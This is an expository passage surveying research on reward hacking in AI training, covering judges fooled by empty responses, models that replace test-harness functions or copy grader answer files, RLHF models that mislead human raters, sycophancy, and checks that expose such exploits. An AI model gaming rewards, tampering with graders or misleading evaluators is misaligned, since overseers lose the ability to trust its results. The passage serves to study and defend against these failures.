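Some judges newer than those in that study rarely accept "Thought process:", but not all of them reject other empty responses. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tried 14 kinds of empty or misleading response on 471 mathematics problems. Qwen3.6-35B, an open model released in 2026, accepted "Thought process:" on 3.2% of the problems but accepted a single opening brace, "{", on 84.7%. Testing it only with "Thought process:", the best-known exploit, would have missed its main flaw. Qwen3.8-27B, also from 2026, accepted "Thought process:" on 1.5% of the problems and the brace on none.

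The same audit shows that removing the question does not reliably fix the flaw. Qwen2.5-7B accepted "Thought process:" on 86% of the problems even though its instructions left out the question. The same model had accepted it on 12% of the MATH problems under Zhao and colleagues' instructions, which also left out the question. The rest of the wording in the instructions probably explains much of the difference.

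A flaw in the judge affects training only if the policy produces responses that trigger it. Lyu and colleagues therefore calculated what they call exposure, the number of rewarded exploits to expect in each training step. It is the number of responses per step, multiplied by the share that follow a given pattern and by the rate at which the judge accepts that pattern. In one run, a first pattern made up 2.13% of the responses and the judge accepted it 61% of the time. A second made up 0.59%, with an acceptance rate of 90%. With 256 responses per step, their exposures were

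$$256\times0.0213\times0.61\approx3.3\qquad\text{and}\qquad256\times0.0059\times0.90\approx1.4 .$$

The policy learned the first pattern, although the judge accepted the second more readily. Twelve of the 36 main runs produced an exploit. The first exploit to take hold had the highest exposure in all twelve, but the highest acceptance rate in only six. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of research on grader errors, similarly concludes that whether a policy can exploit an error matters more than how often the error occurs.

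Exploits took hold only when the policy trained on hard problems, even though the judges accepted the patterns equally often on hard and easy ones, at 14.7%. The difference came from the learning algorithm, which compares eight responses to the same problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If the judge accepts a share $q$ of them, each accepted response gets a weight of

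$$\sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}} .$$

On hard problems, the flawed judges accepted about a fifth of the responses, which gave a weight of roughly 1.9. On easy problems, they accepted nearly two-thirds, which gave a weight of about 0.7. The choice of questions therefore affected whether the policy learned an exploit, even though the flaw in the judge stayed the same.

The team repeated four runs with a rule that rejected one chosen pattern, and the policy still learned an exploit in every run. In two of them, the rule blocked the exploit that had previously come first, and another took over only 10 steps later than the original had in one run and 20 steps later in the other. All these runs used one small policy. It almost never produced any of the 14 patterns on its own, so the team had first trained it on examples that contained them.

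Wrong answers that look right are harder to catch than empty ones, especially when the judge has no reference answer. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on school mathematics problems, using the model's own verdicts on its answers as the reward and a format that suppressed its reasoning. The share of answers the model approved rose from 72% to 94%, but the share that were correct stayed near 20%. Replacing the judge would have helped little, since even a panel that accepted an answer only when models from three families agreed accepted 55% of the wrong answers.

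Zhou cut the judge's false-positive rate from 71.9% to 1.2% by making it commit to its own answer before using the response. A judge that works this way accepts a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake, so its false-positive rate cannot exceed its own error rate on those problems. Zhao and colleagues suspected that large judges fail differently, by comparing their own solution with the reference and neglecting the response. The danger is also smaller when the policy is usually right. With step-by-step reasoning, the policy started out correct on 84% of a related set of problems, and after training its approval rate exceeded its accuracy by only about 9 percentage points.

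An exploit can survive a change of judge, questions and grading format all at once. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B against a small judge that reasons before it gives a score. The policy learned to avoid the user's request and to add text that misled the judge. The larger model gpt-oss-120b also gave these responses high scores, and new instructions aimed at the trick did not help. The small judge had learned from gpt-oss-120b's verdicts, which may explain why the trick worked on both. But it also worked on Arena-Hard, a separate benchmark where GPT-4.1 compares pairs of responses, and the policy beat the baseline model about 90% of the time in creative writing. Liu and colleagues found the exploit by reading the policy's responses.

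Stronger judges reduce exploitation. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a model on medical and science questions, using a judge that checked each response against a list of criteria called a rubric. At regular intervals, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 rechecked the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met. When GPT-4o-mini was the judge, the share of these criteria that all three models rejected rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. When gpt-oss-120b was the judge, the share stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

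The judges made similar kinds of mistakes in both subjects, most often accepting a response that met only one part of a two-part criterion. A better judge could not make up for what the rubrics left out. Even when gpt-oss-120b was the judge during training, strong judges that worked without a rubric preferred the original model's responses to the trained model's, which were more complete but less accurate and less concise.

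Training against an imperfect judge does not always lead to an exploit. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) reports training against seven imperfect graders on a task where a program could also score every response exactly. An LLM judge was among the graders that did no harm, because its errors preserved the ranking of the responses. The studies that found exploits mostly used small or inexpensive judges, so they don't show how well the strongest models of late 2026 would resist exploitation.

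### A test harness that submissions could replace

The programs for all the problems in a training set usually go through the same test harness, the code that runs the tests and reports the result. A flaw in the harness therefore affects the grading of every problem, even though programs may seem easier to grade than prose because a computer can run them on tests.

In one experiment, researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on 992 medium and hard problems from the programming site LeetCode. They deliberately left a flaw in the test harness that let a submitted program replace the function that evaluated it. Before training, the model exploited this flaw, or tried to, in 0.09% of its answers. It usually learned the exploit within 80 to 100 training steps.

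The researchers then tested the model on problems it had not trained on. About 79% of its answers passed the harness only because they replaced the evaluation function. Another 14% replaced the function but also solved the problem. The harness would therefore have shown a success rate of at least 93%, and testing on new problems alone would not have revealed the exploit.

Ground-truth tests exposed the exploit because it could not change their results. They showed that at most 21% of the programs were correct. The same model, trained without the flaw in the harness, exploited the evaluation in almost none of its answers. The ground-truth tests alone could not identify the 14% of programs that were correct but also replaced the function, since those programs passed. Finding them required checking what the submitted code did.

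*Wrong the Same Way* (2026) describes two competing accounts of exploits like this one. In one, training amplifies them, and in the other, the trained model mostly inherits them from the original. The rise from 0.09% to 79% in the LeetCode experiment supports amplification. The experiment also suggests that exploits take hold at different exposure levels in different setups. With 256 responses per step, its initial exposure was at most about 0.23, whereas no exploit in the main runs of Lyu and colleagues took hold below 1.92.

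The researchers also tried adding an LLM judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, to watch for the exploit. When they removed the answers it flagged from the training data, the model still learned the exploit in two of three runs. The judge was a second grader with its own flaws. In one of these two runs, the answers grew much longer, and the judge was least accurate on the longest ones. Penalizing the flagged answers gave better protection, but the model learned less about solving the problems. The ground-truth tests worked much better in place of the judge, and penalizing the answers they identified reduced the exploit to about zero.

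Larger models that act as agents can also exploit flawed evaluation setups. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 models multi-step tasks in which they could use tools and take shortcuts around the intended work. Exploit rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Tightening the setup, for instance by restricting which files an agent could read, cut the rate by 87.7% without reducing the agents' success.

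Thaman graded the agents' results where the agents could not interfere, by recomputing the correct output on hidden data. This caught an agent that had invented plausible figures for a report. But another agent found the correct answers in a file meant for the grader and copied them. Its output passed the check, and the copying was visible only in the log of files it had opened.

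## Evidence on human raters

People who rate answers on many topics are a shared part of the reward channel, just as a reward model or a test harness can be. A rater who has three minutes to check an answer about history usually has three minutes for one about chemistry. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) lists other weaknesses known from earlier research: people take shortcuts, overlook subtle errors, and tend to approve answers that are assertive, long or flattering to their views. Limits of expertise depend more on the topic, since a chemist may catch a mistake in chemistry but miss one in law.

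Training can pass these weaknesses on to a model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), language models learn from people's choices between responses, much as OpenAI's simulated robots learned from choices between video clips. If people overrate confident answers, a reward model trained on their choices can learn to do the same on any topic.

### Three minutes to check an answer

Wen and colleagues tested whether RLHF makes a model's mistakes harder for people to catch. They used two tasks with known answers. In the first, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. Three to five readers with no time limit had already determined the right answer. In the second, a model wrote a program, which counted as correct if it passed every test for the problem. Problems had 34 tests on average.

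The team trained two small models, one per task. For the reading task, they tried a general reward model trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' responses to their own prompts, and a task-specific one trained on people's judgments of similar arguments. For programming, the reward was 1 if the program passed the two simplest tests. The team chose this rule to imitate people, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study.

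Human evaluators then judged answers to 250 problems per task, without knowing whether each answer came from the model before or after training. In the reading task, 35 evaluators could read the passage and had three minutes per answer. In the programming task, ten students who knew Python had ten minutes per program. Evaluators earned more for correct judgments.

| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers approved |
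|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

The share of correct answers barely rose in any of the three cases. The last column shows the false-positive rate, counting only problems the model got wrong both before and after training. With the task-specific reward model, evaluators were wrong more than half the time after training.

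After training, the reading model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read, and some of its wrong programs passed every test the evaluators thought of. The evaluators spent slightly longer on these programs than on those written before training, so they had not become careless.

The known answers revealed the problem. In the reading task, they came from a different kind of rater, people who had unlimited time and had never seen the model's arguments. Changing the question would not have revealed the problem, because approval rose on average over hundreds of questions. Wen and colleagues did not vary time or expertise separately, so their results don't show how much extra time would have been enough.

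### Later doubts about the experiment

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems in the code for this experiment. During training, the software cut the passages so short that 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models' input left out the passage entirely. The policy could therefore seldom work out the right answer, and the reward model could score arguments only on how good they sounded. The software also cut short about a third of the programming problems.

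Chandna and colleagues reran the reading task with the general reward model. They gave the full passage to both the policy and the reward model, switched to the newer Llama 3.1, and let the policy reason before answering. The policy's accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed near 50%. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance. Accuracy still did not fall as the reward rose, so the missing text was probably not the only cause of the original result.

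Wen and colleagues reply, in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, that cutting long inputs short is common in popular training software. They also say they withheld the passage from the task-specific reward model to imitate raters who have no time to check a long text.

The critics did not repeat the human study or rerun the other two setups. The finding that people approved more wrong answers from these particular models therefore still stands, but it is weak evidence that well-run RLHF produces such models. The rerun also suggests a remedy, which is to let the reward model see the passage so that it can check arguments against it. OpenAI's white lines similarly let evaluators see where the gripper was. But the policy was also given the passage, so we cannot tell from the rerun how much the better-informed reward model contributed.

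### Rating a purchase before and after delivery

A more direct test keeps the same raters and changes what they know. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) did this with a shopping chatbot in *RLHS*. Participants had to find a product that met a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and could learn about product features only by asking the chatbot. They rated the chatbot after deciding whether to buy. Those who bought something then learned whether it met the requirement, and everyone gave a second rating.

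The study compared two versions of the chatbot, both trained on the preferences of a larger language model that played the customer. The simulated customer judged one version right after the conversation, but judged the other only after learning something about how the purchase had turned out. The table shows how 200 human participants rated the two versions on a scale from 1 to 5, and how often they regretted their decision.

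| Training feedback | First rating | Second rating | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right after the conversation | 3.74 | 2.65 | 64% |
| After the outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 23% |

The two chatbots scored equally well on the first rating, but one had learned to exaggerate, for instance by claiming that a television had 8K resolution when it did not. Its score dropped on the second rating because of this exaggeration. The same people gave both ratings, so a difference in taste between groups cannot explain the drop.

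Asking about other products would probably not have helped, because the first ratings were already averages over ten shopping scenarios. In simulations with restaurant recommendations and course advice, training on immediate feedback again raised satisfaction while making the advice less useful. In all three settings, the customer judged the advice before finding out whether it was true.

### How a small preference for agreement grows

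Raters may also reward a response for agreeing with the user. A model is called sycophantic if it endorses a user's stated view even when that view is wrong. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) identifies when training makes sycophancy more common.

When a prompt reveals a false belief, light training makes the model more likely to endorse that belief if the original model's responses that endorse it have a higher average learned reward than those that correct it. This condition follows from the exponential tilt, as it did for the robots that opened the wrong drawer.

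Shapira and colleagues then trace the gap in reward back to the raters. Let $P(y_1\succ y_0)$ be the probability that a rater prefers an endorsing response $y_1$ to a correcting response $y_0$. Their measure of bias is the average log-odds of that choice:

$$B=\mathbb{E}_{y_1,y_0}\left[\log\frac{P(y_1\succ y_0)}{1-P(y_1\succ y_0)}\right].$$

If the reward model can fit the raters' preferences exactly, $B$ equals the average reward for endorsing responses minus the average reward for corrections. $B$ can be negative even if endorsing responses win most comparisons. Suppose they win 60% of the time against nine out of ten corrections but only 1% of the time against the tenth. Then $B$ is about −0.10, and light training makes the model slightly less sycophantic.

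A small bias can have a large effect. Suppose raters prefer the endorsing response 60% of the time in every comparison, so that $B$ is about 0.41, and the original model endorses false beliefs in 20% of its responses. Training raises that share to 27% if the penalty for moving away from the original model has a weight of 1, and to 94% if the weight is 0.1.

To see how often the condition holds, Shapira and colleagues modified factual questions so that the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged a right one. For each prompt, they generated 64 responses that endorsed the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models. The endorsing responses had the higher average score on 30–40% of the prompts.

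They also sampled several responses to each prompt and kept the one the reward model scored highest. Sampling more responses made the chosen one more likely to be sycophantic on prompts where endorsing the error had the higher average score, and less likely on the others. The reward models therefore usually scored correcting the error higher than endorsing it, but the exceptions were common enough to matter.

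*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined raters' choices in three public datasets. The share of comparisons in which raters preferred the more agreeable response exceeded the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one by 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF, which used paid crowdworkers, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena, and 1.5 in Community Alignment, which recruited people in five countries. The preference was often strongest where the user was right and agreement was appropriate. This counts against the idea that raters simply like flattery, although a model could still learn from such data that agreement is rewarded.

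### New topics, opposite views and other raters

Moving to a new topic does little to expose this bias, because the bias favors whatever view the user holds. Shapira and colleagues note that $B$ can be positive for prompts on both sides of the same issue. Keeping the topic and reversing the user's view is more useful. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) reports how often a model agreed with each side on 18 topics. On tea versus coffee, the model agreed with one side in 100% of trials and with the other in 95%. On the shape of the earth, it always agreed with one side and never with the other. By the paper's criterion, the model was sycophantic on seven of the topics.

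This test doesn't need a new rater, but someone has to compare the two conversations, because a rater who sees only the tea drinker's conversation has no reason to object. The test also works only because its designers suspected sycophancy and chose a variation that would reveal it.

Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but did not test, that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the responses, since that person may share the mistaken belief. If so, independent raters would produce less sycophantic models. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that the preference for agreement when a user made an invalid moral claim varied across datasets: it was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. The choice of raters could contribute to this difference, but the datasets also differ in their prompts, responses and instructions.

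Users may also give a model lower ratings for keeping to its answer when they disagree. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave GPT-5.4-mini different instructions and had 200 people discuss policy questions with it. When told to put accuracy first, the model kept to the right answer on 81.9% of factual questions after repeated challenges, compared with 59.6% without special instructions and 8.7% when told to agree. People rated the version told to put accuracy first lowest for respect and satisfaction, and rated the other two about the same. The study measured accuracy and ratings on different tasks and did not separate the effect of disagreement from that of a colder tone, so it does not show that people prefer wrong answers.

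### The GPT-4o update

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. It began rolling the update back on April 28. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions.

The GPT‑4o update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the sycophancy to focusing too much on short-term feedback.

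Before the release, OpenAI's automated evaluations and a trial with a small number of users generally looked good. OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs ratings, so this one relied on some of the same kind of feedback as the new reward. The users presumably asked about whatever they liked, which gave the trial about as much variety in prompts as a test can have. More users of the same kind, rating in the same way, would probably have given the same encouraging result.

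Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, though none explicitly reported sycophancy and some were more concerned about its tone. The company's release checks did not test for sycophancy. OpenAI weighed the testers' impressions against the users' approval and released the model, a decision it later called wrong.

User feedback was also among the signals OpenAI monitored in the two days after the release, when the problem became clear. So some users did notice the problem, even if their quick ratings in the trial had missed it. OpenAI has published no figures for any of these signals, and it calls its explanation of the cause an early assessment. It later said it would add tests for sycophancy, let testers' concerns block a release even when user trials look good, and give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

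### Do differences between raters cancel out?

Raters differ in what they know, like and notice, but collecting more ratings averages out only their independent errors. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) point out in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that an error the raters share remains even if they never influence one another, as it does with cameras that share a defect. They hypothesize that stressful working conditions change what many raters reward, but they have no data showing that this happens.

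In the study by Wen and colleagues, between 71% and 90% of the evaluators, depending on the setup, made more errors after the model's training, so a few gullible people cannot account for the result.

A panel deciding by majority vote could even have approved more wrong answers than a single evaluator. With the task-specific reward model, an evaluator approved 41.0% of wrong answers before training and 65.1% after. If these rates applied to every wrong answer and five evaluators judged independently, the majority would approve 33% before training and 77% after. As with repeated verdicts from an LLM judge, voting helps only while each evaluator is usually right. To do better, the panel would need evaluators who are less likely to make the mistake, for example because they have more time or already know the answer.

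## Which changes to the reward channel can expose an exploit

Evaluators who share a weakness keep it when the topic changes, and so does a camera when the objects in front of it change. To expose a flaw of this kind, an engineer has to change the reward channel and see whether the behavior keeps its score. Such a deliberate change, or channel perturbation, can separate solutions from exploits if it meets three conditions:

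1. It alters the part of the channel under suspicion.
2. A correct solution keeps its score.
3. The suspected flaw does not survive the change.

OpenAI's gripper earned reward by moving in front of an object so that it appeared to grasp it. New software for fitting the reward function would not expose this exploit because it would leave the misleading camera view unchanged. Dimming the lights until nobody could see the arm would change the view, but a real grasp would lose its score too. A sharper camera in the same place would preserve the score for a real grasp, but a gripper in front of the object would still appear to be grasping it. A camera looking from the side meets all three conditions because it changes the view, preserves the score for a real grasp, and removes the score for the fake one.

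### What one good check does to the odds

In the earlier calculation, passes in new environments left the odds at 6 to 1 in favor of a legitimate behavior over a shared-channel exploit. Now suppose the engineer changes the channel in a way that 90% of legitimate behaviors pass and only 10% of exploits pass. The odds become

$$6\times\frac{0.9}{0.1}=54\ \text{to}\ 1\ \text{after a pass},\qquad 6\times\frac{0.1}{0.9}=\frac{2}{3},\ \text{or 2 to 3, after a failure}.$$

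Passing one test with a changed reward channel clears a behavior, which passing in a hundred new environments could not do. If the behavior fails, there is still a 40% chance that it is legitimate.

If the engineer instead adds a second grader with the same flaw, that grader approves exploits as readily as honest work, so the odds stay at 6 to 1. A third or fourth grader of the same kind wouldn't change them either.

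### Rescoring, rerunning and retraining

An engineer can use a changed reward channel to rescore a recorded behavior, rerun the policy or retrain it. Rescoring usually takes the least work and is the easiest to interpret, because the behavior stays the same and any difference in score comes from the channel. But the recording has to contain the information the new channel needs. For example, a video from the front can't show everything a camera at the side would have recorded.

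Rerunning the policy solves that problem, because the new camera can film a fresh attempt. But the policy may act differently this time. A policy that also uses the camera to steer may fail when the camera moves, even if it was not exploiting the reward.

Retraining tests whether the changed channel still leads training to an exploit. It takes the most resources, and a good result does not rule out an exploit in the old policy. It can also reveal new exploits, as Lyu and colleagues found when they blocked one empty response and the policy learned another. Luo and colleagues used re-rendered robot scenes for both rescoring and retraining.

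### Renaming the trains

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) introduced a rescoring method called Isomorphic Perturbation Testing and applied it to logic puzzles about trains. Each puzzle describes some trains, their cars and the direction each train travels. The model has to find a rule that explains the directions.

In the simplest example, train0 has a red car and goes east, and train1 has a blue car and goes west. A good answer is the rule "a train goes east if it has a red car". A model can instead write that train0 goes east and train1 goes west, which explains nothing. The usual verifier runs the answer on the listed trains and checks the directions, so it accepts both answers.

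The new method scores the same answer again after renaming the objects. Train0 becomes t1, its car becomes c1, and so on, while the colors and directions stay the same. The rule about red cars still gives the right directions, but the list fails because it uses the name train0, which no longer exists. Helff and colleagues count an answer as a shortcut if it passes with the original names and fails with the new ones.

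To expose the exploit, the test must rescore the model's old answer against the renamed puzzle without letting the model answer again. If the model saw the renamed puzzle, it could write that t1 goes east and t2 goes west, and the usual verifier would accept that too. Rerunning the model on renamed puzzles is therefore an ordinary invariance test, which the exploit passes.

Helff and colleagues gave each model 1,000 puzzles across four levels of difficulty. The table shows the models that used shortcuts, and also GPT-5 mini at low effort. Its last column adds the shortcuts to the puzzles actually solved, which gives the total the usual verifier would have reported.

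| Model | Shortcuts on the 500 easier puzzles | Shortcuts on the 500 harder puzzles | Hardest 250 solved | Hardest 250 apparently solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0 | 4 | 50% | 50% |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 1 | 82 | 44% | 68% |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 0 | 32 | 23% | 30% |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 0 | 0 | 8% | 8% |
| GPT-5 nano | 37 | 331 | 3% | 77% |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 3 | 10 | 2% | 5% |

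On the hardest puzzles, the usual verifier would have ranked GPT-5 nano first, GPT-5 mini at high effort second and GPT-5 third, which is the reverse of their true order.

About 92% of the shortcuts were on the harder half of the puzzles, though nearly three-quarters of all shortcuts came from GPT-5 nano. With more reasoning effort, GPT-5 mini produced more shortcuts and more real solutions. Some shortcuts looked like rules, such as when GPT-5 wrote that a train goes east if it has car0_1 or any of several other named cars, which is still a list of the examples.

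Helff and colleagues link the shortcuts to reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check. None of the tested models that lacked this training used a shortcut. However, two OLMo-3 models trained this way also used no shortcuts, and the researchers could only presume how OpenAI had trained its models.

Two training runs give more direct evidence. Both started from the same 7-billion-parameter OLMo model and ran for about 500 steps, with a maximum reward of 10. One used the usual verifier for its reward and the other used the verifier with renamed objects, and the team tracked both scores throughout each run. In the first run, the two scores rose together until about step 250. Then the usual score kept rising while the score with renamed objects leveled off, and the gap reached about 3.5 points. In the second run, the gap stayed near zero.

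Isomorphic Perturbation Testing is an invariance test that checks whether a score stays the same when names change, but it applies the change to what the verifier checks and keeps the answer fixed. It catches only exploits that depend on names. A model could describe each eastbound train in full, by the color, length and load of every car, and join the descriptions with "or". This answer would survive any renaming, although it memorizes the examples as thoroughly as the list does. It would pass both verifiers, so the gap between their scores would be near zero and would not reveal the flaw. Testing the answer on trains the model had never seen would be a better check.

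### Tests the agent has not seen

A programming agent that can read its tests can write a program that works only on those tests. The usual precaution is to grade the program on hidden tests as well. *EvilGenie* measured how well this works with coding agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 154 hard contest problems. The agents could read and edit the visible tests and the script that ran them. The benchmark held back 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten.

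Fourteen programs passed every visible test and failed at least one hidden test. On review, seven were reward hacks and three were heuristics, which handle many inputs without solving the general problem. The other four were honest attempts, but three were too slow and one missed an edge case.

Some bad programs also passed the hidden tests. Three heuristics from Anthropic's agent passed every test because the tests covered the possible inputs poorly. The hidden tests came from the same collection as the visible ones and had the same gaps.

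On the problems with clear specifications, about 262 legitimate programs passed the visible tests, and four of them failed a hidden test. Eight programs passed the visible tests without properly solving the problem, and five of these failed a hidden test. As a rough estimate from these rates, odds of 6 to 1 that a program is legitimate become about 16 to 1 if it passes the hidden tests and about 1 to 7 if it fails. Failing was therefore strong evidence against a program, while passing was only moderate evidence in its favor.

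GPT-5, used as a judge that read the code, did better on the same problems. It caught every known case, and its only false alarm was a legitimate program with an adjustable parameter. However, reviewers checked only a sample of the programs that no automated method had flagged, so some cases may have gone undetected.

### Grading out of the agent's reach

Hidden tests do not help if the program can tamper with the code that runs them, as the model trained on LeetCode problems learned to do. The remedy is to grade somewhere the agent can't reach. In some early training tasks for Beam, an open-weight model, the agent and the verifier shared a running environment. The *Beam Model Technical Report* calls this "generally not robust to reward hacking", and Beam's developers later gave each its own environment.

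Full separation is difficult because a grader of software has to run the agent's program. Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026), in *Multi-step SWE*, attacked early versions of their benchmark's verifiers to find weak points. In one attack, a background process overwrote the file that held the reward. In another, a planted copy of the test runner reported that every test had passed. The finished verifiers work on a copy of the agent's files and rebuild the program from its source code. They run it under an account that cannot write the reward or read the expected outputs.

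Another attack targeted a task to speed up a cryptographic library, in which the verifier reused inputs when timing each function. A program that stored its outputs and returned them when an input was repeated appeared to run 194 times as fast as the original code, compared with 38 times for the reference solution. Zeng and colleagues now change the input on every timed call, which makes the stored outputs useless and should hardly affect a function that computes each result. The trick would still have worked if the program had been timed on a different computer.

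A program that contains memorized answers still contains them wherever it is graded. For tasks with public test suites, Zeng and colleagues therefore also grade on altered tests. In their Ethereum task, for example, they change the account balances, which changes the expected outputs.

### Adding a sensor

When an exploit relies on the limits of what a sensor can show, an engineer can add another sensor that the exploit must also fool. Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) studied what can still be done when an exploit fools every sensor in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*.

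Their simplest dataset consists of short programs about a vault that starts with a diamond in it. A robber and a protector change the vault, and three measurements then record how shiny its shiniest item is, how hard its hardest item is, and whether its printed description contains the word "Diamond". In one example, the robber takes the diamond and leaves a rock that is just as hard. The protector's code had already made the other two measurements indicate a diamond whatever the vault holds, so all three wrongly indicate that the diamond is still there.

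Roger and colleagues trained language models to predict the measurements, reasoning that a model that accurately predicts tampered measurements may represent the tampering internally. They then trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the models' internal activity to separate real successes from fake ones. They trained one probe on cases where the measurements disagreed, since a disagreement suggests that something interfered with at least one of them. They hoped this probe would also recognize cases where interference had falsified all the measurements.

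Four methods beat simple baselines on the vault programs. The probe trained on disagreements did best on invented stories about an AI system that must make a profit and may deceive its auditor, but it was far from perfect. The simple baselines did better than the special methods on another dataset, where the measurements were test results and the question was whether a program was correct. A wrong program that passes some of its tests leaves no strong sign of tampering for a probe to learn from, and the models predicted the test results poorly.

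The models were small and the researchers constructed the tampering by hand, so the results do not show how well such probes would work on exploits that training produces. Even without a probe, an engineer can inspect the cases where sensors disagree. But additional sensors help only if enough of them are free of the flaw, as Everitt and colleagues' condition on the number of observers requires.

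For robots, the extra sensor is often another camera, or more images from the same one. *RoboJev* (Chen, 2026) describes a success detector that receives ten images from the main camera and the last image from any other cameras. On attempts from laboratories and robots outside its robot training data, it separated successes from failures with an AUROC of 0.890, compared with 0.776 with only the final images.

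A person who labeled 200 public robot videos for Chen found the result unclear in 65 of them, and some outcomes were impossible to see. Replacing the judge can't recover an outcome that the camera didn't record.

### Rewording the instruction

Rewording the instruction to a reward model takes almost no effort, and a correct solution should keep its score if the meaning is the same, but in practice the score often changes. Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, collected 2,390 recordings of real robots and 21,673 paraphrases of their instructions. When general vision-language models graded the recordings, a paraphrase could change the verdict on the same recording from failure to success. Larger models and explicit reasoning did not reliably fix this, although models trained to score robots were much more stable. *GridWM-Judge* reports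 similar instability in simple grid worlds, where verdicts also changed with the order of the evidence and the way the scene was drawn.

A lower score after rewording is therefore weak evidence of an exploit. Suppose rewording makes 30% of honest attempts and 40% of exploits fail. If the odds that an attempt is honest start at 6 to 1, a failure lowers them only to 4.5 to 1, and a pass raises them to 7 to 1.

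Rewording also fails to expose many flaws, but changes that should alter the score can reveal some of them. Calling the middle drawer "the second one down" would probably not have exposed Robometer's failure to tell drawers apart. Luo and colleagues exposed it by naming a different drawer, which changed the meaning.

### Asking a different grader

Adding a second grader is useful only if it makes different mistakes from the first. Software engineers have long known that separately written programs can share mistakes. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had programmers independently write many versions of the same program. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures had been unrelated.

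Language models also share errors more often than chance would predict. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choice. In a larger set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them.

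Kim and colleagues found that a model that grades other models against its own answers overrates those less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company.

A grader with a different design may not expose the exploit either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared LLM judges with decision models, which return a probability for each permitted verdict and write no text. All of them judged the same 5,003 pairs of a response and a grading criterion, which humans had also judged. On the errors that a decision model called Jev made with the most confidence, LLM judges from three companies gave the same verdict 96.0% of the time, compared with the 50.3% expected if errors were independent. For a second decision model, Perplexity's Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%. The same companies' more expensive models repeated the errors too.

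Some of these errors may be differences of convention. Most of the judges scored responses lower than the human raters did, perhaps because the raters followed habits that the written criteria leave out. Still, judging from these figures, a second grader may add little evidence. Suppose a new grader approves 98% of legitimate behaviors and 96% of the exploits that fooled the old one. Its approval would raise the odds that a behavior is legitimate from 6 to 1 to about 6.1 to 1. If it approved only 50.3% of the exploits, the odds would rise to 11.7 to 1.

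A replacement judge that doesn't share the flaw can still expose it immediately. For example, GPT-4o would have exposed the empty responses that Qwen2.5-72B accepted. An engineer can test a new judge on known exploits to find out whether it shares a known flaw.

### When honest work fails

Every check on a reward channel also fails some legitimate behaviors. If legitimate behaviors outnumber exploits 6 to 1, about 857 of every 1,000 behaviors are legitimate and 143 are exploits. The check described earlier, which legitimate behaviors pass 90% of the time, would fail about 86 of the legitimate behaviors and 129 of the exploits, so two in five alarms would be false.

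If exploits are rarer, most failed checks are false alarms. If the odds start at 600 to 1 in favor of legitimacy, failing the same check lowers them to about 67 to 1. A failed check is then a reason to look at the behavior more closely, but rejecting it outright would usually be a mistake.

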